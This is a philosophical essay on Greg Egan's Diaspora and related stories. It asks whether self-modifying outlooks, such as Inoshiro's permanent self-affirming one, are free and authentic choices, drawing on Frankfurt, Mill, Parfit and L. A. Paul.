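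Choosing a child's seed is harder to excuse than choosing the child's schooling. Konishi's parents can select a child's temperament, so they could choose children who were likely to enjoy mathematics and dislike being touched. Those children might stay for life and say truthfully that they had never wanted to leave. Nozick saw in his imaginary case that if the creator of a world could decide what its inhabitants wanted, he could make them love it, and any world would pass the test. Nozick therefore ruled this out, and Bader suggests that generating the inhabitants at random could achieve the same result.

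Konishi makes a few of its citizens almost exactly this way. Nobody chose Yatima's traits to suit the charter, and ve leaves the polis. One emigrant doesn't prove much, especially when a disaster prompted the move, but Yatima's departure shows that a Konishi seed and upbringing don't always produce a loyal citizen.

Software also lets citizens change their own preferences, which Nozick did not plan for. Bader notes that Nozick's test makes sense only while people's preferences stay the same, because otherwise the standard of what is best keeps changing. A citizen who is unhappy under a charter can emigrate, as Yatima does, or install an outlook and become happy without leaving. A polis full of contented citizens might therefore have an excellent charter, or a bad one to which they have adjusted themselves.

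### Who runs a polis?

Egan says little about government in Chapter 1. Konishi's citizens made a decision about life and death when they programmed the conceptory to end damaged psychoblasts, but Egan doesn't say whether they voted on it or what happened to anyone who disagreed. He also doesn't say who could change the polis's definition of self-awareness, or who may amend a charter.

The closest thing to a legal dispute in the chapter is Inoshiro's fury when the orphan copies vis tag, which ends in name-calling. No judge or court appears there or in Egan's synopsis. Perhaps citizens seldom need one, since they can't injure each other's minds and have little property to fight over, though they could still lie, break promises or pester each other. The chapter also doesn't specify whether a polis may expel a citizen or turn away an immigrant. Nozick's scheme depends heavily on the answer, because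 a right to leave is of little use to someone no other community will accept.

The most serious gap is what happens when a polis mistreats its own members. In Nozick's scheme, the minimal state would step in to protect the right to leave. The Coalition is the obvious candidate for that role, and it can organise joint projects, since the polises share a calendar and upgraded their hardware together in 2750. But chapter 1 mentions it only twice, once as a network of forums and once in Gabriel's welcome, and gives it no laws, officials or police.

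Even a Coalition willing to use force might arrive too late. If rescuers needed a month to dig down to a polis buried as deep as Konishi, prisoners running at full speed would experience the wait as about 66 years.

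## How does an outlook change what a citizen values?

A citizen who is unhappy in vis polis can stay and change what makes ver happy by installing an outlook, which is software that runs in vis exoself. For example, a citizen who wants to like opera can use an outlook to acquire the taste before a performance begins, whereas a flesher would have to listen to a lot of opera and might still not like it.

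Symbols compete for a place in a citizen's conscious thoughts, in what Egan calls an "endless thousand-strand argument", and an outlook biases that competition. What a citizen notices, admires or wants to do next depends on which symbols tend to win. The seed and experience have already influenced this, but an outlook takes effect at once, and the citizen chooses it.

An outlook usually changes what a citizen values by working with motives the citizen already has. Ellis, in *Artificial Self-Creation in the Science Fiction of Greg Egan*, quotes Egan's remark that outlooks often build on "ancestral reasons-to-be-cheerful" that survive in most citizens' minds. An outlook can therefore strengthen an old pleasure that the citizen hardly notices any more, without adding a foreign motive.

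Such a shift can reverse a preference without changing any belief. Suppose a citizen rates an hour's activity by scoring its order and its surprise out of ten. At first, order counts for 80% of the overall rating and surprise for 20%. Then ve installs an outlook that changes the weights to 30% and 70%.

| Activity | Order | Surprise | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a proof | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
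| Viewing an artwork | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

The citizen still sees that the proof is more orderly than the artwork, but cares less about that. A real outlook would be messier, because the symbols that weigh things up also steer attention. A citizen might notice things in the artwork that ve would have missed before, so the scores would change along with the weights.

### Yatima and the artwork

Early in the novel, Yatima runs an outlook for the first time. Inoshiro gives ver a temporary one to help ver appreciate an artwork ve wants Yatima to see. Yatima hesitates because ve is afraid of changing who ve is, then runs it and feels "distinctly modified". Egan writes that the balance has shifted in "the tug of war between all the symbols" in Yatima's mind, and that the ordinary buzz of consciousness has a slightly different tone.

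"I'm still myself. I think," Yatima says. Inoshiro replies that this is a pity.

Yatima can tell that something has changed, so ve must still remember what vis mind was like a moment earlier and be able to compare, which is some reason to believe ver. But Yatima is right to say "I think", because the outlook has just altered the mind making the judgment. Inoshiro can't independently confirm it, because ve is running the outlook too.

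Ellis considers this the least harmful of Egan's cases, which seems right. Yatima knows roughly what the outlook is for, nobody can make ver run it, and it will end. But ve takes Inoshiro's word for what it contains. Konishi's operating system keeps other people's software out of Yatima's exoself, but it does not inspect what Yatima chooses to let in. An outlook labelled as an aid to enjoying sculpture could also make its user trust its author a little more. The user would have agreed only to the labelled effect, and the added trust would make them less inclined to object afterwards.

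### Staying cheerful between the stars

When Carter-Zimmerman sends a thousand copies of itself to the stars, most of the citizens on board suspend themselves until they arrive. The Star Puppies stay awake for the whole flight. They take the form of creatures adapted to life in space, live in a scape that represents the ship's hull, and run outlooks that give them constant joy in the universe around them. Without these outlooks, they would risk going mad.

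Here an outlook protects a choice the Puppies had already made. They wanted to experience the journey, and an unaided mind might not have survived it intact. Years of monotony would also have changed them, probably more than the joy does and in ways none of them wanted.

Constant joy has a drawback, however. People can learn something about how their lives are going from ordinary pleasure because it comes and goes. If the Puppies enjoy every hour equally, they cannot use their enjoyment to judge whether staying awake was a good idea. A Puppy who had made a terrible mistake would feel much like one who had not. They would need another way to find out, perhaps by asking before departure what they hoped to gain and checking later whether they had gained it.

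### Peer and his table legs

Egan had written about similar machinery before *Diaspora*. Sandberg (2021), in *Post-Human Design*, a chapter about devices that extend the self, traces the word "exoself" to *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), an earlier novel about uploaded people. Egan used the word for supervisory software that supports a digital mind and can supply information, monitor the mind's state and change that state on request.

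Peer, one of the uploaded people, has set his exoself to give him a new vocation at random intervals. At one point he has made 162,329 table legs in his workshop and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he mastered higher mathematics and added several important results to group theory. Earlier still, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and before those he spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain. He found each vocation "utterly engrossing" while it lasted.

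Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complex Novelty*, an essay on what would make a very long life worth living, calls this passage "utterly horrifying". He argues that carving another table leg teaches Peer nothing new, so if Peer is going to rewrite himself to enjoy it, he might as well rewrite himself to enjoy tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky also takes the scene to mean that Peer has run out of better things to do. One commenter replied that the exoself picks tasks at random, and that the table legs happened to follow some harder ones.

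The commenter's reading fits Egan's wording better, since Egan says that the vocations arrive at random, but it answers only half of the complaint. Even if the universe is still full of interesting problems, Peer can't notice that he is neglecting them, because the exoself also supplied the taste by which he would judge. Unlike an orphan, who gets random traits without being asked, Peer agreed to the random selection. But he agreed only once, as a different person with other interests, and he never chose one particular interest, such as table legs, over another, such as opera.

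Someone who modifies their own mind may literally become somebody else. Peer began as a copy of a man named David Hawthorne, and has since altered both his mind and his past. In *Attempting Immortality*, Farnell (2000) quotes Egan's description of him as an "endless series of people", joined only by "the faintest thread of memory". Another character in the novel wonders at what point radical self-transformation becomes death. Farnell thinks Peer passes that point, and that by the end he has abandoned any claim that Hawthorne is immortal.

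The citizen Hermann treats the same predicament as a joke. Ve entered the polises in the original Introdus and has remade vis personality so often since then that ve calls verself vis own great-great-grandchild. Vis usual icon is a segmented worm with six human feet, copied from an M. C. Escher drawing. If ve has run at full speed for most of that time, ve could have lived through about 700,000 subjective years by 2975. That would be a slow rate of change, with each of the four generations averaging well over a hundred thousand years.

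If we take the joke seriously and treat the first Hermann as an ancestor, vis decision to begin the changes cannot count as the present Hermann's consent to the result, because people are not bound by what a great-great-grandparent agreed to. Each Hermann chose only the next one. But Hermann talks about the earlier selves as family, and people do not usually speak so fondly of strangers who replaced each other, so ve may be one very old person who has changed a great deal.

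### "Axiomatic"

Egan's short story "Axiomatic" (1990) puts a similar device inside a biological brain. Customers in the story seem to find buying an implant as easy as buying a paperback. According to passages Karen Burnham quotes in Strange Horizons, the implant sends out nanomachines that connect to the relevant parts of the brain, then runs for a preset time, "anything from an hour to infinity". Some implants alter the senses, such as by giving the colour blue a taste. Others fix a belief in place, such as "I am happy in my job."

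The makers copy these beliefs from the brains of people who hold them, instead of trying to translate a sentence into neurons. A customer therefore gets the belief as somebody has lived with it, including everything that goes with it.

The narrator, Mark Carver, lost his wife, Amy, to a killer five years earlier. He wants revenge, but he has always believed that human consciousness is the most sacred thing in the universe, and he knows that no amount of grief will make him act against that belief. He buys an implant that will convince him, for three days, that human life is nothing special. He reasons that the implant will determine what he believes, but he will still choose what to do about it.

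The change works, and it affects more than how Carver sees the killer. Before Carver kills him, he comes to see his own love for Amy as absurd too. "She was meat, she was nothing," he thinks, and five years of pain vanish. He carries out the killing anyway. When the three days are over, his old beliefs come back, but he remembers how peaceful he felt without them and wants that peace again "for the rest of my life". He admits that part of him finds this repugnant, but he dismisses the feeling because it "won't last", and as the story ends he is about to make the change permanent.

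An outlook shifts the balance among many values, whereas Carver's implant locks in a single belief and leaves the rest of his mind to adjust. The implant is more destructive, even though he changes only one thing, because nearly everything he cared about rested on the belief that people matter.

### Wanting to want something

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to say when a desire is really someone's own. He held that people and animals both have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Someone has a second-order volition when ve wants a particular desire to be the one that moves ver to act, and Frankfurt thought that having such volitions makes a being a person. Someone has freedom of the will when ve is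 free to have the will ve wants.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a pair of drug addicts who both crave the drug and will both take it. One hates the craving and wishes it would not move him to act, so when it does, he is in a sense a bystander to his own action. The other is glad to have the craving, and only he has made it his own.

The art outlook does well by this standard. Yatima has little first-order desire to look at the artwork, but is willing to find out what it is like to have one. The outlook supplies that desire, and ve agrees to take it on. Ellis reports a reply by the bioethicist David DeGrazia to the worry that a taste acquired this way is less authentic than one acquired through years of study. DeGrazia discussed a woman named Marina who wants to change her personality with medicine instead of therapy. He argued that the shortcut would still be authentic because Marina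 would choose it based on her own values and her own idea of herself.

People already use similar but cruder devices. Sandberg stretches Egan's word "exoself" to cover any system that works closely with the self and extends the mind or body, including watches, fitness trackers and even Wikipedia. He gives the example of the writer Ron Hale-Evans, who wanted a "mental exoskeleton" that he could program one day to make himself less lazy the next. Hale-Evans settled for index cards and an alarm that went off at intervals, which he compared to a child's crayon drawing of an exoself.

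An alarm clock gets people up as they had planned, even when they would rather stay in bed. Sandberg observes that many such gadgets discipline their wearers in the name of higher-order desires like health and efficiency, but he calls these desires "socialized". This is a problem for Frankfurt, because a wish about one's wishes can come from advertising or a pushy friend, just as a craving can. If Yatima wants to like avant-garde art only because Inoshiro keeps sneering at mathematics, it is not obvious that this second-order desire is more truly Yatima's own than vis first-order love of mathematics. Frankfurt answered that the person has to identify decisively with one side. That may be the best anyone can do, though people sometimes identify decisively with things they have absorbed from others.

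Carver is a harder case. Ellis argues that he has freedom of the will and uses it, since he wants to be able to kill and makes himself able to. But Carver wanted to be moved to kill the man for Amy's sake, and the implant removed his love for Amy along with his horror of killing. When he finally acted, he did not have the will he wanted, because he had lost his reason for wanting to act. This does not excuse him, since he bought the implant with a killing in mind, and Frankfurt held that a person can be responsible for acting freely even if he could not have chosen any will he liked.

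A chosen value, then, is a citizen's own only so far as it matches what the citizen wanted before the change. The earlier desires matter because Frankfurt's theory considers how someone's desires fit together but takes little account of how they came to fit, which is a weakness when outlooks can change them. We could cure the unhappy addict by removing his craving, but we could also make him glad of it, and he would then pass Frankfurt's test as easily as the other addict. An outlook that installs both a desire and approval of that desire will always produce a citizen at peace with verself, whatever the desire is.

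Frankfurt worried that unresolved conflict among a person's second-order desires could leave that person unable to act, or acting without really taking part. Carver seems close to this after the three days, when he both longs for the implant's belief and is disgusted by it. He ends the conflict by removing his objections, which will make his mind more unified but hardly shows that he was right to remove them.

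### Who judges the result?

In the toy example, the citizen rates an hour of proofs at 7.8 and an hour of art at 3.4 before installing the outlook, so a life devoted to art looks worse and ve should refuse the outlook. After installing it, ve rates art at 6.9 and proofs at 4.8, so going back looks worse. Ve is sincere in both judgments. If a friend asks whether ve is glad to have changed, ve will say yes, but ve would have said yes after almost any outlook that made ver like the life it led to.

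Fleshers face a milder version of this. The philosopher L. A. Paul has pointed out that having a child can change what a person cares about, so neither the childless person nor the parent is an obviously neutral judge of the decision. But a parent changes over months and years, while arguing with friends and noticing what ve has lost, whereas an outlook can change a citizen's values without any of that.

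A standard that depends on neither set of values would help. Ellis borrows one from Nietzsche, who urged people to overcome what they are. Ellis concludes that a change is right if it carries someone towards a higher kind of self and leaves room to go further. This gives a clear reason to dislike Carver's choice of a fixed belief for life. But a citizen who values contentment over striving could ask why ve should accept Nietzsche's goal, and Ellis would need a further argument to persuade ver.

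A citizen could also try to predict the result by running the kind of unthinking model of verself that Paolo used in "Wang's Carpets", with the outlook installed. This would be very useful for catching surprises, and might well have warned Carver about Amy. But if the model only shows that the citizen will be delighted, ve still has to decide whether a future delight that ve now finds pointless is a reason to go ahead.

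### Setting a time limit

Yatima's outlook and Carver's implant are both designed to be temporary. This is a safeguard, because the old values return without anyone having to persuade the changed mind to give up the new ones, so a mistake would be brief. Yatima can look back at the artwork with vis usual tastes and decide whether the experience was worth having.

But Carver is not quite the same judge when his old beliefs return. He now remembers what it was like not to grieve for Amy, which he had never known before the implant. The memory undermines his old beliefs and pulls him towards one he would once have found monstrous, that Amy was worthless. With the art outlook, such a change could fairly be called learning, since having enjoyed a kind of sculpture is good evidence that it contains something to enjoy. Carver's relief, however, shows only that his pain was bad, and he mistakes the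 comfort of the belief for a sign that it is true.

A time limit also doesn't undo what someone did before it expired, so Carver's victim stays dead. Yatima only looked at some art, which is one reason vis outlook seems so harmless.

Enforcement is a further problem in a polis, because the exoself obeys its citizen even after the citizen's values change. If ve comes to love the outlook, ve can presumably cancel the deadline. Ve could guard against this by telling the exoself beforehand to ignore any such order until the time was up. The restoration would then go ahead against the citizen's current wishes, on the authority of vis earlier self.

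Most people would side with the citizen's earlier self if the outlook lasted an afternoon. The choice is less clear after a gigatau, which is nearly 32 years to a citizen at full speed. By then ve might have friends and half-finished work that make sense only under the new values, and switching back on schedule would wreck them. A time limit protects the citizen who set it only if it is short, because ve may become a different person over a long one.

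A waiting period might do more good than a deadline. A citizen could decide in advance not to reinstall an outlook until ve had lived without it for, say, ten times as long as ve had lived with it. That would give ver time to feel the force of vis old reasons again, and to find out whether ve still wanted the change once the memory had lost some of its appeal. Carver would have had to wait a month. But he could also have set the implant to infinity, and then the waiting period would never have begun.

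## Was Inoshiro free to choose beliefs ve could never give up?

In chapter 6 of *Diaspora*, Inoshiro permanently changes verself, as Carver was about to do at the end of "Axiomatic". Ve and Yatima have tried to warn the fleshers about the gamma-ray burst, but many did not believe them, and most are now dead. Inoshiro takes it very hard and decides, alone, to run an old outlook which, in the words Ellis quotes, imposes "a hermetically sealed package of beliefs". These include a doctrine of what a self is and the belief that there is no point in striving for anything.

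Inoshiro once found the idea of dead fleshers funny. In chapter 1, as the gleisners take aim at their asteroid, vis eyes gleam as ve says, "One slip of the laser, and the fleshers die in pain!" Ve then reassures Yatima that the citizens would be all right because they have backups. When the fleshers do die, the citizens survive as ve said they would, but the deaths leave Inoshiro distressed.

Egan calls the outlook "universally self-affirming". Nobody who runs it can change vis mind afterwards or be talked out of it. Yatima tries to persuade Inoshiro anyway, and thinks "What you are now is not Inoshiro", but Inoshiro disappears rather than go on talking. The narrator says that Inoshiro has destroyed vis old self and created a new one, and that "no one else had the right to question this", or the power to reverse it.

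Inoshiro still owns vis exoself, and the polis's operating system would let ver delete the outlook in an instant. Ve never will, because ve no longer has any motive to. Someone running an ordinary outlook might get bored with it or listen to a friend's objections. A sealed set of beliefs includes reasons to dismiss both. For example, someone who believes that striving is futile will also see no point in reconsidering that belief.

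### Vis own choice

Inoshiro's defenders can first point out that nobody pushed ver to adopt these beliefs. Ellis accepts that ve acted with freedom of the will in Frankfurt's sense, since ve wanted to have different desires and gave them to verself. Ve was also in real pain, which might have lasted longer than any flesher's, because citizens do not age and, at full speed, can experience 800 years of mourning in a calendar year.

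Konishi apparently also lets a sane citizen choose to die. That is a reason to allow a change that left Inoshiro alive and content, but not a decisive one, because permission for a greater loss does not always cover a smaller one. Many people think that a patient may refuse life-saving treatment but may not sell herself into slavery.

Letting anyone undo such a choice would also be dangerous. A power to repair minds by force would be a power over everyone, which is why Konishi accepts a right to madness. Whoever held that power would also have to tell a sealed outlook like Inoshiro's from an ordinary conviction, which is difficult because most deep values protect themselves to some extent. A mother offered a pill that would stop her caring about her child would refuse it, whatever she was told she would gain. She can still learn that she was wrong about what the child needs, and Inoshiro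 perhaps can't learn anything comparable. But this looks like a difference of degree, and an official with the power to unseal minds would decide where to draw the line.

### Mill and the slave

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should let people run their own lives, even badly, as long as they harm nobody else. He made an exception for a man who sells himself as a slave. "It is not freedom," he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Mill respected voluntary choices partly because a man who chooses something probably finds it desirable or at least endurable, and staying with it when he could leave is further evidence that he does. A slave cannot leave, so his staying is not evidence of this. By selling himself, he also gives up all later use of the freedom that was supposed to justify the sale.

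The point about evidence also applies to Inoshiro. If ve had kept an ordinary outlook for a thousand years, vis friends could reasonably conclude that it suited ver. But ve could never give up the outlook ve chose, so they would see ver content for a thousand years whether or not it suited ver.

The comparison with slavery is weaker in other ways. A slave has a master and usually wants to escape, whereas nobody gives Inoshiro orders and nothing ve now wants is out of reach. This makes the outlook gentler than slavery, but it also means Inoshiro has no unhappiness that would lead ver to ask for help.

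Mill's remedy does not apply to Inoshiro. Mill wanted the law to treat the contract as void, so that no court would send back a slave who walked away. Konishi has no contract to void, because the outlook itself prevents Inoshiro from giving it up, and the only way to end it is to rewrite Inoshiro's mind. Mill never proposed doing anything like that to the man who sold himself, so a citizen could accept Mill's whole argument and still have to leave Inoshiro alone.

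Another point in Mill should worry Konishi more. When people harm only themselves, he allowed others to respond with advice, instruction, persuasion and, if necessary, avoidance. A liberal society can do without force partly because its members can argue with one another. The outlook makes Inoshiro immune to argument, so others can only avoid ver, and Yatima soon emigrates to another polis.

Mill also thought that someone who has led others to build their plans around him owes them something, even where the law should leave him free. Inoshiro had drawn Yatima into most of their adventures, then made verself a stranger without discussing it first. Inoshiro may have treated Yatima badly even if Yatima had no right to stop ver.

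### A decision made in grief

Mill's other useful example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, they may warn him but must then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that stops him from thinking properly.

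A warning would probably not have helped Inoshiro, who presumably knew that the outlook was permanent and may have wanted it for that reason. The exception for states of mind is more promising, but a grieving person, unlike a delirious one, can usually understand a contract and give reasons for signing it. Inoshiro was also right that a great many people had died and that ve had failed to save them.

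But to choose a permanent remedy sensibly, ve had to judge that the pain would be permanent too, or close to it, and someone in the worst of grief is badly placed to judge that. Ve may have had more subjective time to think than the calendar time that passed. If ve had mourned for a subjective century before running the outlook, it would be hard to call the choice hasty. Ellis doesn't say how long Inoshiro waited.

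According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, tragedy can permanently change a person's outlook on life, and nobody can predict how the death of someone close will feel, even when they see it coming. So the deaths on Earth had probably already changed Inoshiro before the outlook did. Ve had not consented to that change, and the Inoshiro who joked about the laser might not have recognised the one who chose the outlook. This is a reason to be suspicious of the choice, but it can't be enough to void it, or no one whom life had changed could make a valid decision.

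### The nineteenth-century Russian

The narrator speaks of an old self and a new one. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, tried to explain what such talk could mean. He compared a person to a nation. Once we know how much the Norman Conquest changed England's people and political system, there is no further fact about whether the nation survived. On the view Parfit explored, a person's survival similarly consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When someone changes enough, we may want to speak of a later self.

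Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document. She may feel she owes her promise to the young man she married, and that this older man can't release her from it.

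Yatima sees Inoshiro much as the wife sees her husband. Ve thinks that vis friend is gone and that the new Inoshiro can't speak for the old one. But the old Inoshiro never asked Yatima for a promise. The young Russian also binds himself to protect ideals he already has, while Inoshiro throws vis own away and commits verself to beliefs that came out of an old piece of software. The older Russian loses the land, but he can still think for himself and complain about the loss, and his wife could still relent.

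Parfit thought that some such promises involve only one self. If a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, the friend can refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. Parfit said the same of extreme stress or pain, and of Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Odysseus gave his orders while he was calm, to protect himself when he no longer would be. Inoshiro did the reverse by choosing, while in great pain, for all the calmer selves that might have followed.

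Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, found a flaw in Parfit's example. Parfit said that a person can plausibly bind only his present self by a promise. But if the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young socialist had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Parfit breaks this principle when he lets the younger man bind the older, yet he relies on its companion to show that the older man can't release his wife. Beck also drew an absurd conclusion from the idea that losing his ideals is like dying. The Russian's wife would now be his widow, so she couldn't revoke the document, which only his wife can revoke.

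The objection weakens Inoshiro's case more than the Russian's. "It was vis own choice" works as a defence only if the old Inoshiro and the new one are the same person. If Yatima and the narrator are right that they are not, one person has made another person's beliefs permanent. The new Inoshiro is then something like a child whose maker designed ver to approve of the design. Schwitzgebel and Garza objected to their cheerful, suicidal space probe on much the same grounds. Even when the most controlling parents in Konishi choose a child's temperament, the child can change it later.

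Beck noted that the Russian keeps many of his memories, traits and projects when he loses his socialism, so he keeps some of his right to release his wife. Inoshiro presumably keeps a good deal too. If identity comes in degrees, perhaps the right to decide for a future self does as well. Inoshiro would then have had some authority over the citizen ve was about to become, though less than over the citizen ve would have been the next morning without the change. Awkwardly, this would give people less right to install a sealed outlook the more it changed them.

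Yatima's verdict may deserve less weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes experiments in which people treated moral character and personality as the most central parts of the self, and saw unwelcome changes as more drastic than welcome ones. Inoshiro stopped caring about the world in which the fleshers had died, which is the sort of change that makes people say someone has gone. Hermann, who calls verself vis own great-great-grandchild, has probably changed far more, but ve jokes about it.

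### Asking the converts

A citizen who is unsure about an outlook would learn little by asking people who already run it, for a reason L. A. Paul gives in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it, and they love it. They say they would never go back, and that you have to be a vampire to know what it's like. Paul replies that your friends now have the preferences of vampires, so their enthusiasm is not much of a guide for a human. You also can't imagine the new life well enough to compare it with the one you have. She thinks many big decisions have this structure, including whether to have a child.

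Praise from people who run a self-affirming outlook is worth even less than praise from vampires. In general, one convert's approval should shift our opinion like this:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of approval if the outlook is good ÷ chance of approval if it is bad)

Suppose an ordinary outlook would please 90% of its users if it were good for them and 60% if it were bad. The second figure is high because an outlook changes what its users like. The ratio of the two figures is 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should think the outlook 60% likely to be good after hearing from one happy user. After ten happy users in a row, if their reports were independent, that would rise to about 98%. Every user of a self-affirming outlook approves of it whether it is good or bad, so the ratio is 1 and no number of happy users would change the odds.

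According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers have replied to Paul that other people's testimony can be enough to make such choices rational. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience they can't describe, and say it is rational to look. That seems right for the box, but the people who report on Inoshiro's outlook are still running it, so it may affect what they report.

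Richard Pettigrew proposes that we add up what all our selves value, past, present and future, with a weight for each. Suppose the old Inoshiro counts life under the outlook as a loss of 100 points, and the new one counts each subjective year of it as a gain of 1. With equal weights, the new Inoshiro makes up the loss after a subjective century, or about six and a half weeks of calendar time. Weighted this way, almost any pleasant outlook that can't be given up will come out ahead if the citizen lives long enough. Pettigrew allows unequal weights, but then someone has to justify giving less weight to selves who are perfectly satisfied.

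Rachel McKinnon's reply to Paul offers Inoshiro a stronger defence. She points out that many trans people suffer severe depression before they transition. Even if they can't know what life afterwards will be like, the alternative is bad enough to make the choice rational. Inoshiro could say the same about vis grief. Ve didn't need to know how it would feel to believe that striving is futile, only that it would feel better than grieving. But this justifies escaping the pain, not making the new belief permanent. Someone who transitions can still say later that it was a mistake. Inoshiro could perhaps have suspended verself, or run an outlook that temporarily dulled the pain without changing the rest of vis mind.

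Paul advises choosing on the basis of whether you want to discover who you will become. That suits a curious person facing a new life, as Inoshiro used to be, but it offers little to someone who wants to stop discovering things, and a self-affirming outlook allows at most one more discovery. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on the ethics of self-transformation, objects that deciding on this basis alone ignores who a person already is and their moral obligations. Inoshiro was already a friend, and had cared enough about the fleshers to go and warn them. Those were reasons against adopting the outlook, and ve could weigh them without knowing how it would feel.

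### Is ve still a person?

Ellis concludes that the outlook leaves Inoshiro "something less than a full person". Ve may still have desires about vis desires, but ve can act only on those the outlook contains, so ve has lost freedom of the will. Ellis adds that ve has given up the progress towards a higher self that Nietzsche demanded, and that the change can be described as suicide.

Frankfurt's theory does not support the first of these charges. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of his account, explains that a willing addict and an unwilling one are both persons, because each has a view about which of his desires should move him. A "wanton" addict is not a person, because he has cravings but doesn't care which of them wins. Inoshiro looks like a willing addict. Vis will isn't free, because ve would keep the outlook whatever ve thought of it, but ve approves of the outlook and does as ve wishes.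 Ellis would have to show that ve has become a wanton. Someone who thinks all striving futile might stop caring which desire moves ver, but Inoshiro cares enough about something to walk out on Yatima.

Drawing on Nietzsche, Ellis thinks Carver does better than Inoshiro because Carver takes a bold step and could still transform himself further. Ellis does hold Carver responsible for the killing. But the ranking is strange, because Carver is also about to make his belief permanent, and he believes that people are worthless. Ellis must be judging by something other than right and wrong if he ranks Carver above a mourner who hurt nobody else.

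Konishi seems to permit suicide, so comparing Inoshiro's choice to suicide would not show that ve broke any rule. The comparison also leaves out the citizen who now exists. If Yatima is right and the old Inoshiro is dead, removing the outlook would end one person's life, against vis will, to bring back another. If Yatima is wrong and this is the same Inoshiro with new opinions, removing it would force treatment on a citizen who understands the offer and refuses it. Neither would be acceptable, and saying that ve is partly the same person doesn't help, because the intervention would then be partly each of these wrongs.

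This defence of Konishi would fail if the old Inoshiro were still in there, suffering and unable to say so, because ve would need rescue and the polis would keep the rescuers out. But Egan describes the outlook as changing what Inoshiro believes and wants, and gives no sign of a second set of wishes underneath.

The narrator is right that nobody may reverse the choice, but goes too far in adding that nobody may question it. Mill would have let Yatima keep arguing against it. The narrator's sentence may express how Yatima feels at that moment, as a citizen of a polis where even a simulated touch counts as a violation of autonomy.

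### One citizen or many?

If LoPilato is right that "many of Yatima's fellow citizens" reprogrammed themselves to live for pleasure, Inoshiro's choice was part of a general retreat. But Ellis describes only Inoshiro, and LoPilato does not mention Inoshiro, so he may have presented one friend's decision as a trend. He is imprecise elsewhere too, describing the diaspora as a single spacecraft when it is a thousand copies of a polis. The change he describes also differs from Inoshiro's, since a citizen who lives for pleasure need not think that striving is futile, and may get tired of pleasure and stop.

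Konishi was inward-looking before the disaster, and some of its citizens may well have become more so afterwards. But Inoshiro's is the only permanent change of this kind that we have good reason to believe happened. The number of citizens who make such a change matters because citizens decide some things together, such as when the conceptory should end a damaged psychoblast. One citizen with unchangeable beliefs is a loss to vis friends, but if most citizens were like that, the polis could never correct its mistakes.

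### Safeguards that touch no one's mind

Konishi could hardly ban self-affirming outlooks. To enforce a ban, the polis would have to inspect what citizens load into their exoselves, which no outside software may touch. It could avoid inspections by delaying every change citizens make to themselves, but then someone who wanted to adopt an outlook to enjoy an opera that evening would also have to wait.

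Mill faced a similar problem with poisons, which people may want for murder or for useful purposes. He thought it too much to demand a doctor's certificate from every buyer, but he accepted a warning label, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the stuff is poisonous. He would also have let the law require the seller to record the buyer's name and purpose and, when there was no prescription, to have a third person present.

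Without altering anyone's mind, a library of outlooks could label an outlook as self-affirming, ask why the citizen wanted it, and hand it over only after a waiting period and in front of a witness. For a citizen running at full speed, a year's wait would last about eleven hours of real time. Inoshiro might have got round the library by writing an outlook verself or copying someone else's. But ve made vis decision alone, and if Yatima had been the witness, the two of them would have had their argument before Inoshiro adopted the outlook, when ve could still be persuaded.

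A trial run would be riskier than it sounds, because three days without grief made Carver want the implant for life. Inoshiro would also have to make the deadline binding in advance. When the pain came back, ve might well choose the outlook again. The trial would be more useful if Yatima spent it with ver and kept a record. Afterwards Inoshiro could watch verself brush off vis oldest friend and judge that behaviour by vis old values. That would avoid part of Paul's problem, because Inoshiro would no longer hold the outlook ve was judging.

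An expiry date has some support in *On Liberty*. Mill cited the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal relations or services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. Mill thought the matter less simple, because other people come to depend on such agreements, but he agreed that there should almost always be some way out. If Inoshiro's outlook lapsed every thirty subjective years and vis old mind had to decide whether to renew it, ve would get long periods of relief and keep vis freedom. Konishi's rule would allow this, since ve would have given the order. But the grief would return each time, and the contented Inoshiro would face something like death on a date vis predecessor had set. By Beck's reasoning, the predecessor had no more right to do that than to bind ver for ever.

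The Russian's own safeguard was a trusted person with a veto. Yatima could not hold a key to Inoshiro's mind and would not need one, because Inoshiro could tell vis exoself to block any self-affirming outlook without Yatima's signed consent. This would work only if an exoself can reject its owner's later orders, but according to chapter 1, a citizen may reprogram it at will. If it can reject them, Inoshiro would be giving up a little freedom to protect the rest, though Yatima could always restore it. Yatima might also change. Beck made this point about the Russian's wife, who after twenty years may have changed as much since her promise as her husband has.

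All these arrangements except the library's depend on the citizen wanting protection from verself. Yatima, who hesitated to run even a temporary outlook, might have set up a veto. Inoshiro would have had to set one up before the disaster, when ve was still disappointed that an outlook had left Yatima the same person.

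## How do citizens, fleshers and gleisners treat one another?

Citizens, fleshers and gleisners live apart, with most of the gleisners out in the asteroid belt, and they rarely fight or help one another. Few citizens ever visit the physical world. Inoshiro talks Yatima into visiting it before the disaster, but eventually loses all interest in it.

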